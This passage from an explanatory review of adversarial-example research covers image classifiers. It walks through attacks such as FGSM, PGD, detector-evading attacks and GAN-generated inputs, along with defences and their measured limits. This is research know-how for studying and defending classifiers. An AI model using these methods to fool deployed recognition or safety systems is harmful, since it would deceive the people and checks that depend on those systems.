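Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on noise. In one version, half of each training batch was noise images, for which the correct output was equal confidence in every class. In a stricter version, they first altered each noise image by up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

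| Test input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| New noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| New noise, altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on a finite sample of noise was enough for the network to handle new noise from the same source, even though noise images can lie almost anywhere in the input space. The second network still failed when an attacker altered the noise, as the network of Goodfellow and colleagues had. Training on altered noise largely fixed this, even though the attack took 200 steps in testing and only 40 in training. The error rate on ordinary pictures did not rise.

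The test attacks all started from the same kind of noise as in training and stayed within the same distance of it, whereas an unconstrained attacker could start from any input. The network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs had not fallen at all, so it had not learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar input in general.

### How much of the surroundings the examples cover

Errors close to real pictures are a different problem, because the defender needs correct answers around every possible real picture but has only a finite number of pictures to train on. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculated how little of the region around real pictures lies close to the training examples.

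They assume that real data lie exactly on a k-dimensional manifold M inside a d-dimensional input space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead away from the manifold. For example, a wire in a room has dimension one and codimension two.

An attacker who may alter a real input by at most ε can reach every point within ε of the manifold of real inputs. These points form a tube around the manifold with the full d dimensions of the input space, and a robust classifier must label every point in the tube correctly. A defender who alters n examples by up to ε trains only on points inside n balls of radius ε around those examples.

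The share of the tube inside the balls follows from their volumes. Let V_m be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions:

V_m = π^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(j + 1) = j! for whole numbers j.

1. Each ball of radius ε has volume V_d ε^d, so n of them fill at most n V_d ε^d.
2. At each point of the manifold, the tube extends a distance ε in all d − k directions that lead away from it. This cross-section is a ball with volume V_(d−k) ε^(d−k). Adding up the cross-sections over the whole manifold gives the tube a volume of at least V_(d−k) ε^(d−k) vol M, provided that ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself.
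3. Dividing the first volume by the second gives the bound:

share covered ≤ n ε^k V_d / (V_(d−k) vol M)

Substituting the formula for V_m gives V_d / V_(d−k) = π^(k/2) Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1), which yields exactly the bound in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 5.

For example, MNIST has n = 60,000 training examples. If k = 10, ε = 0.1 and vol M = 1, then nε^k is 6 × 10^-6, and only the ratio of the two ball volumes depends on d.

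| Dimensions d | Codimension | V_d / V_(d−10) | Share covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.55 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.010 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| 784 | 774 | 3.4 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-16 |

The share falls because in high dimensions most of the tube's volume is near its outer surface. A ball centred on the manifold reaches that surface only directly above its centre. At d = 784, the defender would need about 3 × 10^20 examples just for the balls' total volume to equal the tube's.

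In the first row, the codimension is 0, so there are no directions away from the manifold and the tube is essentially the manifold itself. The balls still cover at most 0.0015% of it, so nearly all new real pictures in this example would lie outside every ball. Networks nevertheless classify most new digits correctly, so they must be right in places that no ball covers.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state that their theorem implies that errors remain only if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. If training also makes the classifier reliable between the balls, it does no harm that they cover only a tiny share.

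### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared one with an adversarially trained network on two parallel square sheets, one for each class. The sheets had sides of 20 and were 2 apart, and the training set was a grid of 450 points. As they added dimensions to the surrounding space, smaller and smaller alterations to the inputs fooled the network. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, mainly when the space had few dimensions. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with the original 450 points, however many dimensions the space had.

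The nearest-neighbour classifier succeeds because both sheets have coordinate zero in every added dimension. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving an input in one of these dimensions increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. As dimensions are added, the balls around the 450 points cover a smaller and smaller share of the tube, but the classifier remains correct throughout the tube.

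Khoury and Hadfield-Menell altered handwritten digits from MNIST by up to 0.5 per pixel to fool an adversarially trained network, and its accuracy fell to 0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of the same images right, but the images had not been designed to fool it. The researchers also fooled this classifier when they attacked it directly, although some of the altered images had begun to look like the digit it chose.

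A classifier that resists small alterations can still mislabel meaningless inputs. Even static has a nearest neighbour among the training examples, so a nearest-neighbour digit classifier will label it as a digit unless the designer adds a rule to reject inputs that are far from every example.

### Whether such errors are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier could avoid errors near real data. They began with data on a sphere of radius 1. On an ordinary globe of this radius, about 55% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. In 784 dimensions, the figure is at least 98.7%. The isoperimetric inequality implies that for any other region covering half the sphere, at least as much of the surface is in the region or within 0.1 of it.

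Suppose a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to class c. The other classes then cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of an input that the classifier assigns to another class. If the examples of c are spread evenly over the sphere, then however the classifier was trained, it either gets the example wrong or can be fooled by a change of at most 0.1 for at least 98.7% of them.

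Real examples are not spread evenly. The theorem takes account of this with V_c, the greatest density of class c compared with an even spread. The probability that an example is misclassified, or lies within ε of an input with a different label, is at least

1 − V_c √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With 784 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this bound reaches zero when V_c is about 80. The theorem then guarantees nothing.

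Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For changes of Euclidean length ε, the bound is 1 − U_c exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), where U_c is the maximum density of the class. If the images lie exactly on a data manifold, U_c is infinite and the bound is useless. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to every image to make the density finite.

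For digits, that density is still at least 5^784, or about 10^548, because the pictures made by changing each pixel of a given picture by up to 0.1 either way fill at most 0.2^784 of the space of possible pictures. The bound then rises above zero only when ε is about 14, and the figure is about the same for a class with a trillion equally likely pictures. An alteration of that length can turn any digit into a uniform grey, because this changes each of the 784 pixels by at most 0.5, and 0.5 × √784 is 14. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for data this concentrated.

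The result also assumes that the classifier labels every input. It need not hold for a classifier that can abstain, although an attacker could still make such a classifier abstain on real pictures. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures distance.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the role of dimension separately, by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of dimensions, but it only doubles the length of the picture vectors and the size of the alteration needed to fool the best possible classifier. Relative to the length of the picture vector, that classifier is exactly as robust as before. Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were much easier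 to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in the training.

A digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 picture. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is at least partly because photographs are more varied than digits and less concentrated in the input space.

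## 2017 and 2018: training on the attacks of the round before

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on altered digits and tested it on new digits altered by the same method. Hamm and Mehra went beyond one round, having the attacker and defender take turns for 80 rounds on digits and 40 on photographs.

### Eighty rounds on handwritten digits

Hamm and Mehra started with an ordinary network that misclassified 2.6% of MNIST test digits. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount η in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. They scaled brightness from −1 to 1, so η = 0.3 shifts a pixel by up to 38 of the 256 grey levels. At that strength, the network misclassified 98.3% of the altered digits.

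The defender then retrained the network on an equal mix of clean and altered digits, all correctly labeled. The attacker computed the gradient of the retrained network and altered the digits again, the defender retrained on the new versions, and so on. Each retraining used only the clean digits and the attacks of the current round. The table gives error rates at η = 0.3. Its last column gives the error rate under a new FGSM attack against the classifier in that row.

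| Classifier | Clean digits | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 80 attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.6% | 98.3% | 56.6% | 8.7% | 98.3% |
| Retrained once | 1.0% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| Retrained twice | 1.0% | 84.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 76.4% |
| Retrained 80 times | 0.7% | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

After one retraining, the classifier misclassified only 1.5% of the round 1 attacks. These were altered test digits that it had not seen in training, so it had generalised from a finite set of attacks to new ones from the same source. The round 2 attacks used the same formula and the same η but took the gradient from the retrained classifier, which misclassified 89.2% of them.

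After the second retraining, the classifier handled the round 2 attacks but misclassified 84.1% of those from round 1, which the previous classifier had nearly always got right. It failed on these because the defender had stopped training on them. Hamm and Mehra did not test a defender who keeps training on all earlier attacks, so it is unclear how much of the back-and-forth such a defender would avoid.

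Many rounds did help. After 80 of them, a new FGSM attack fooled the classifier on only 4.3% of digits. But the images from round 1 still fooled it on 35.2%, and an attacker could reuse them because they lie within the same distance of the original digits. The 4.3% therefore mainly reflects how poorly FGSM works against this classifier, and is weak evidence of its worst-case error. At η = 0.4 the gap was wider, with error rates of 3.1% on new attacks and 68.8% on those from round 1.

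### Allowing for the attacker's reply

A defender who retrains in rounds treats the latest attack as fixed. In the minimax problem, the defender instead looks for the classifier settings u that give the lowest average loss f(u, Z) after the attacker has replied with the worst permitted pictures Z. Hamm and Mehra simplified this by assuming that the attacker moves each picture xᵢ in proportion to the gradient, to zᵢ = xᵢ + η∇ℓ. A change in u then affects f in two ways. The classifier responds differently to the altered pictures, and the attacker also produces different pictures. By the chain rule,

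df/du = ∂f/∂u + (η/N) Σᵢ (∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂u)(∂ℓ/∂xᵢ)

where N is the number of pictures. Ordinary adversarial training uses only ∂f/∂u. The sum is the gradient of a penalty, so the defender can take the attacker's reply into account by minimising

f(u, Z) + (η/2N) Σᵢ ‖∂ℓ/∂zᵢ‖²

The penalty is large when a small change to a picture would change the loss a lot, so minimising the penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to such changes. Hamm and Mehra alternated for 100,000 steps between attacking the current classifier and slightly adjusting its parameters.

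At η = 0.3, the resulting classifier's worst error rate across the gradient attacks was 14.4%, compared with 35.2% after 80 rounds of retraining. Most of this improvement came from updating the attacks continually. The same training without the penalty gave a slightly lower worst error rate, 13.0%. The penalty did help at the other three strengths, most of all at η = 0.4, where it lowered the worst error rate from 35.5% to 22.1%. Its effect may be uneven partly because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. A small change in u usually does not change the sign, so the pictures do not change in the way the derivation assumes.

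### An attacker that learns

The second attacker in the study is a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units each. It takes a picture and its correct label and returns an altered picture within η of the original. Hamm and Mehra trained it to raise a given classifier's loss. Once trained, it could alter any new digit in a single pass.

FGSM had fooled the minimax classifier on 3.6% of digits at η = 0.3. An attack network trained against the same classifier fooled it on 100% under the same limit, and on 49.8% even at η = 0.1.

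Retraining on FGSM examples sometimes made a classifier easier for the attack network to fool. At η = 0.1, the network succeeded on 69.7% of digits against the undefended classifier, 90.9% against the one retrained once, and 78.6% against the one retrained 80 times.

Hamm and Mehra also ran the reverse test. They trained a classifier, again with a sensitivity penalty, against an attack network that kept learning, and then trained a new attack network against the finished classifier. At η = 0.3 the new network fooled it on only 1.8% of digits. A network of this design can produce an unlimited number of different alterations by adjusting its weights, so the classifier had learned to withstand a very large class of attacks. FGSM, which was not used in training, fooled it on 11.6% of digits. The minimax classifier did much worse against the attack network, but FGSM is a weak test, and Hamm and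 Mehra do not report results against a gradient attack with many steps.

They repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a smaller η and a simple classifier that misclassified 22.2% of clean pictures. In each row of this table, both attacks target that row's classifier.

| Data | Training of the classifier | Error under FGSM | Error under attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, η = 0.3 | Ordinary | 98.3% | 100% |
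| MNIST, η = 0.3 | Against FGSM, with penalty | 3.6% | 100% |
| MNIST, η = 0.3 | Against attack network, with penalty | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, η = 0.08 | Ordinary | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10, η = 0.08 | Against FGSM, with penalty | 46.2% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, η = 0.08 | Against attack network, with penalty | 77.5% | 26.6% |

Training against the attack network gave good protection from FGSM on digits but almost none on photographs, where training against FGSM gave slight protection from the attack network. The better attack to train against therefore depends on the data.

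The rounds also went differently on photographs. After one retraining, the classifier misclassified 47.0% of the attacks from its own round and 53.3% of those from the next, so the main difficulty was fitting even the current attacks. After 40 rounds, its error rate under a new FGSM attack had fallen to 33.8%, but the attack network fooled it on 79.7% of photographs, a higher rate than for the undefended classifier.

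### The choice of attack class

Hamm and Mehra described a trade-off between large attack classes, which are hard to train against, and small ones, which leave out the worst attacks. Their experiments clearly support the point about small classes but provide less evidence about large ones, because Hamm and Mehra never tried to train against every picture within η of a digit.

They do suggest a compromise, in which the defender lists m types of attack and minimises the loss under whichever is strongest at the time:

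min over u of max {f(u, z₁(u)), …, f(u, z_m(u))}

The list could include attack networks of several designs, but Hamm and Mehra left this for future work because of the computation required. The defence would still be trained only against the types that someone had thought to list.

These experiments do not test the argument about unconstrained attackers. Every attack stayed within η of a real picture, so none was static or a drawing made from scratch. The minimax classifier failed on slightly altered digits that its training could in principle have included. The experiments therefore show that one method of attack does not adequately cover a bounded set of pictures.

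That bounded set is also huge. At η = 0.3, each digit has at least 39^784 permitted variants, or about 10^1247. The argument from vastness could therefore be applied to the bounded set too. If defenses failed because of the number of permitted pictures, a larger set around each digit should make defense even harder.

### Strong attacks made afresh

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a limit twice as wide. It scales brightness from 0 to 1, so its limit of ε = 0.3 for digits lets each pixel shift by up to 76 grey levels. Each digit therefore has at least 77^784 permitted variants, or about 10^1479, including every variant permitted in Hamm and Mehra's experiments at η = 0.3.

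They searched this set with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit and takes many small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel past the limit back to it. For digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. Each time a picture came up in training, they attacked the current network from a new random starting point and trained on the result, so the network never had a fixed adversarial dataset to memorise.

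This procedure needs no sensitivity penalty if the search finds the worst picture. According to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the defender can then treat that picture as fixed when working out how to adjust the network. The theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly for networks with ReLU units or for an approximate search, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

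The loss has many separate peaks within the limit, so an attack might stop at one well below the highest and miss the worst picture. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks they reached were about as far apart as random points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no extreme outliers.

This regularity matters because a defender can inspect only a tiny fraction of 10^1479 pictures. If the peaks are about equally high, the few that a search finds are a good guide to the height of the others. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could exist, so the experiment does not prove that the network is safe within the limit.

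The resulting digit classifier got 98.8% of clean digits right, and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. This defence was much better than the other study's despite the larger permitted set, but the two studies used different networks, and Mądry and colleagues did not test their classifier against a learned attack network.

They also trained networks on FGSM attacks, but these networks failed against PGD when the limit was large. FGSM generates such a narrow range of pictures that a network can learn to recognise their pattern and read the correct label from it. When the limit was small, FGSM produced nearly the same pictures as PGD, so it was a reasonable substitute.

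*SORA* (2026), a paper on training methods that need less computation, reports an extreme case of this failure. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a method called ZeroGrad classified 50.6% of clean pictures correctly on average, and 69.1% of pictures altered by FGSM, so the attack had made the pictures easier to classify. Ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 1.1%.

Network size also mattered. Very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify clean pictures well. A classifier that must be right throughout a region around each example needs a more complicated boundary between classes than one that only has to separate the examples.

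Photographs remained much harder to defend than digits. A large CIFAR-10 network trained against seven-step PGD attacks classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven-step attacks and 45.8% under 20-step attacks. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the network were weaker, leaving accuracy at 64.2%.

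The digit classifier's accuracy also fell sharply as ε rose beyond 0.3, the limit used in its training. Training on worst cases inside a bounded set therefore gave little protection outside it, where most of the images available to an unconstrained attacker lie.

### Bounded defences since then

Researchers now compare bounded defences on a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, which tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. Some of these attacks use the model's gradients and others use only its outputs. The organisers also invite outsiders to design adaptive attacks against the listed models, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

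The highest reported accuracy for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels out of 255 is 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues reached it in *MeanSparse* (2024) by modifying an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.71%. At many points inside the network, they replaced values close to their average with the average itself, so that small disturbances there have no effect. They report 44.78% for CIFAR-100 and 62.12% for ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4 levels.

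The replacement also makes the network's gradient zero at those points, which can hamper gradient-based attacks. An adaptive attack designed for this modification would therefore be a useful further test.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two scores are less than two points apart, so the disagreement makes little difference overall.

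The Bartoldson network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, largely because of scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training pictures.

They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how accuracy depends on model size, data quantity and data quality. Their formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network.

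In a small test, people also labelled around 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the attacks, because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fit their original label. A network that gives such a picture a different label may be correct. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people in the study.

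Models that resist bounded attacks are also less accurate on clean pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of clean pictures right, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When he compared each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points, and 17.5 for CIFAR-100.

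Another reason developers keep returning to weaker training attacks is that they need less computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, but it works very well in half its training runs and collapses in the other half. With an added safeguard, all four test runs succeeded, and a small CIFAR-10 network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A method with many attack steps still scored higher, but it took several times as much computation.

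All these CIFAR-10 scores apply to the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel. Another norm can allow a large change to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard under several norms. Their accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when only the worst result for each model was counted.

### Detectors trained on attacks

A defender can also leave the classifier as it is and train a second network to recognise attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to the middle layers of a classifier. They made an altered version of every training picture and trained the detector to tell the two apart. People could not see the alterations, but on CIFAR-10 the detectors were right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, whereas guessing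 would be right half the time.

Each of these detectors was tested on the attack it had trained on. Metzen and colleagues then tried the detectors on other attacks, using photographs from ten ImageNet categories. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary with another class. The iterative attack and DeepFool each had two versions, one based on the maximum norm and one on Euclidean distance. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

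| Detector trained on | FGSM | Iterative, maximum | Iterative, Euclidean | DeepFool, maximum | DeepFool, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 80% | 61% |
| Iterative, maximum | 88% | 87% | 74% | 83% | 66% |
| Iterative, Euclidean | 63% | 61% | 90% | 69% | 78% |
| DeepFool, maximum | 89% | 89% | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| DeepFool, Euclidean | 84% | 81% | 88% | 83% | 85% |

With only 500 test photographs, differences of two or three points mean little, but the larger differences are clear. A detector trained on FGSM was only slightly better than guessing on the Euclidean version of DeepFool. One trained on the maximum-norm version of DeepFool did well on all five attacks, and matched the FGSM-trained detector at detecting FGSM.

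On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool. As in Hamm and Mehra's experiments, the best attack to train on changed with the data. Detectors trained on small alterations usually recognised larger ones from the same attack, but not the other way round.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector's success on new attacks depends on how similar different attacks' alterations are to one another. If they are similar, the detector can learn what they have in common, even if many other alterations would also fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to use those other alterations.

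Metzen and colleagues also tested such an attacker. At each step, the attack combined the direction that would fool the classifier with the direction that would fool the detector, weighted by a number σ between 0 and 1. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did hardly better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then trained a detector against this attack, generating new examples throughout training as Mądry and colleagues did. This detector was right more than 70% of the time for every σ they tried.

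In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, with attacks designed for each.

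## 2018 to 2025: image and Go systems tested on attacks they had not seen

Before 2018, researchers tested most defences of neural networks only against norm-bounded attacks, which change a real picture by no more than a set amount. Gilmer and colleagues found this restriction in well over fifty papers. Such tests can include a new attack method, but only one that produces pictures close to real ones.

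### What a norm misses

Many of those papers assumed that an attack must escape human notice and used the norm to measure what people notice, but the norm measures this poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of the numbers in the vector, yet hardly anyone will see the difference. In a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible under the maximum norm. Two pictures at the same Euclidean distance from an original can also look very different, one almost untouched and the other obviously damaged. Raising the limit ε to allow the harmless shift would therefore allow the damage too.

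Real attackers also have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An intruder who must pass both a face-recognition camera and a human guard would choose a disguise that convinces the guard, since patterned glasses would fool only the camera.

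The standard tests were unreliable even for bounded attacks. By 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their developers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign called "hardness inversion", in which a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so such a score means the researchers carried out the stronger attack badly.

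Without a norm bound, researchers can't copy the label of a nearby real image, so people have to judge each attack image themselves.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues based their contest on such human judgements. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote that attackers might, for example, photograph birds, render them with 3D software, edit several pictures together, or generate new ones with a neural network.

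Letting the model abstain on attack pictures helps the defender a great deal, because the model does not have to classify every strange picture of a bird correctly as long as it detects that the picture is strange.

The other rules favoured the attacker. Attackers would receive the model's code and trained weights, and each team could submit up to ten pictures a day. A single confident error would break a defence. The organisers planned to publish new attacks every week, and any later defence had to withstand all of them. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. Defenders could therefore train on the published attacks, but to win they also had to withstand unpublished ones.

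Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first rotated and shifted pictures. The second, SPSA, estimated the gradient from the model's outputs and used it to make bounded changes to pixels. The third, the boundary attack, started from a picture the model already got wrong and moved it closer to the original. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to do well on these without resisting other attacks. Their scoreboard gives each model's accuracy when it answers for 80% of the pictures.

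| Task and model | Ordinary pictures | Rotated and shifted | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, undefended | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two digits, trained against PGD | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Bird or bicycle, undefended ImageNet network | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, entry of January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, entry of December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

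Training a digit classifier against projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues had done, gave no protection at all from rotations and shifts.

Brown and Olsson had promised to open the full contest once someone beat the warm-up attacks. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato claimed to have done so with the December 2019 entry. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the claim and preparing to launch. The project's last recorded change was in September 2020, and the organisers' note was still there when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the page in July 2024. The full contest therefore appears never to have opened. The warm-up showed that defenders can beat three attacks they know about, a result that even pessimists about learning from attack data would accept.

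### Pictures generated from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated attack pictures from scratch instead of altering real ones. (This is Yang Song of Stanford, not the Song of the shellcode study.) They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator g turns a label and a vector z of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Their version also has an auxiliary classifier c that predicts each picture's class.

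Suppose the attacker wants a 7 that the target classifier f takes for a 1. The generator stays as it is, and the attacker searches for a vector z that makes the following sum as small as possible:

−log f(1 | g(z, 7)) + (λ₁/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(7 | g(z, 7))

The first term is small when the target classifier confidently classifies the picture as a 1. The second keeps each of the m numbers in z close to a random starting value zᵢ⁰. Without it, the search might end at the same picture every time. The third is small when the auxiliary classifier, which takes the place of a human judge during the search, still classifies the picture as a 7. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

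Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then chose a label or "N/A" for each picture, and the majority decided. When Song and colleagues tried this procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

Two of the target classifiers had certified defences. Such a defence can provide a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel to a particular picture will make the classifier get it wrong. The other three had adversarial training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces, which the classifier had to sort into male and female.

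| Classifier | Success of bounded attacks | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first certified defence | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits, second certified defence | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The first column gives the share of real pictures that a bounded attack can turn into errors. For the second, Song and colleagues took only generated pictures that the classifier seemed to get wrong, and counted how many the judges assigned to the intended class. The 88.8% is therefore the share of these apparent errors that people confirmed, not the classifier's failure rate on unusual digits. The share was lowest for the 1s, at 48.3% and 57.3% for the two certified defences.

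The attack did not disprove the certificates, as Song and colleagues note. The proofs cover only images close to particular real ones, and the generated digits were outside those regions.

Song and colleagues raised ε until a bounded attack worked as well as their generated digits against the first certified defence. This took changes of up to 0.31 per pixel. People asked to pick the altered digit out of a pair were right 92.9% of the time. The generated digits looked more natural, but people still picked them out 76.8% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

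Most of the pictures fooled only the network they were made for. An ordinary network of a different design correctly classified 92.7% of the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained one. That figure fell to 73.8% when the attacker could also add noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attacker who cannot inspect the defender's model, or a close copy of it, would therefore have much less success.

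Song and colleagues explain why the search works by extending the account of how small changes to pixels add up. If the classifier's score depends almost linearly on the generator's random numbers, small changes to all of them can also add up to a large change in the score, while the generator keeps the picture recognisable.

### A generator that keeps learning

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, adapted the generator itself to the classifier by training it both to produce realistic pictures of a given class and to make the classifier get them wrong. These aims conflict. When they trained a generator from scratch on both, the gradients of the two losses ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. They therefore trained the generator only for realism at first, then fine-tuned it, including the attack at randomly chosen steps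 and using the remaining steps to restore realism.

They tested the method on the second of the two certified classifiers. Mechanical Turk workers assigned 80% of the misclassified digits to the intended class. The digits were not copies of training examples. Ten that looked similar to real examples each differed from the closest training digit by at least 0.838 of the brightness range in some pixel, far beyond the certified 0.1. A fine-tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the search by Song and colleagues because it needs only one pass per picture.

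Dunn and colleagues then trained the classifier on attacks in rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the generator against the current classifier, produced 80,000 attack pictures, and added them to a collection of the original training data and all earlier attacks. They trained the classifier on the whole collection until it classified almost all of it correctly. The next round started again from the original, realistic generator.

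After 30 rounds the collection contained about 2.4 million attack pictures, and fine-tuning could still raise the share of generated pictures that fooled the classifier to over 80%. In this experiment, keeping the attacks from every round did not end the cycle of attack and defense. Hamm and Mehra had left that question open because their defender threw away the attacks of earlier rounds.

The same kind of training quickly stopped the attack by Song and colleagues, within a run of 300 training steps. The difference comes from the attacker rather than the size of the input space, since the generated digits have 784 pixels in both cases. A fixed generator can produce only a limited range of pictures, so the search finds nothing once the classifier is right throughout that range. A generator that adapts can move to a range the classifier has not seen, and Dunn and colleagues think it is unlikely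 to run out of new ranges.

The results of the 30 rounds call for caution. People had checked attacks on other classifiers, not this one, so some of the later pictures may have fooled it because they no longer looked like the intended digit. The defender also trained on the intended labels. If people would have disagreed with a fifth of them, as they did in the test on the certified classifier, many of the labels it learned from were wrong.

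Dunn and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet classifier with BigGAN, a large generator of photographs. After 40 steps of fine-tuning, more than 99% of BigGAN's pictures fooled the classifier. In harder experiments that targeted one particular wrong answer, a standard score of picture quality typically dropped from 70 to 12.

### What the judges notice

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest held that year, in which staff scored entries made from 5,000 private images. An altered picture had to keep the meaning of the original and be clear enough for people to identify the object. This standard is closer to asking judges what a picture shows than asking them whether someone has tampered with it.

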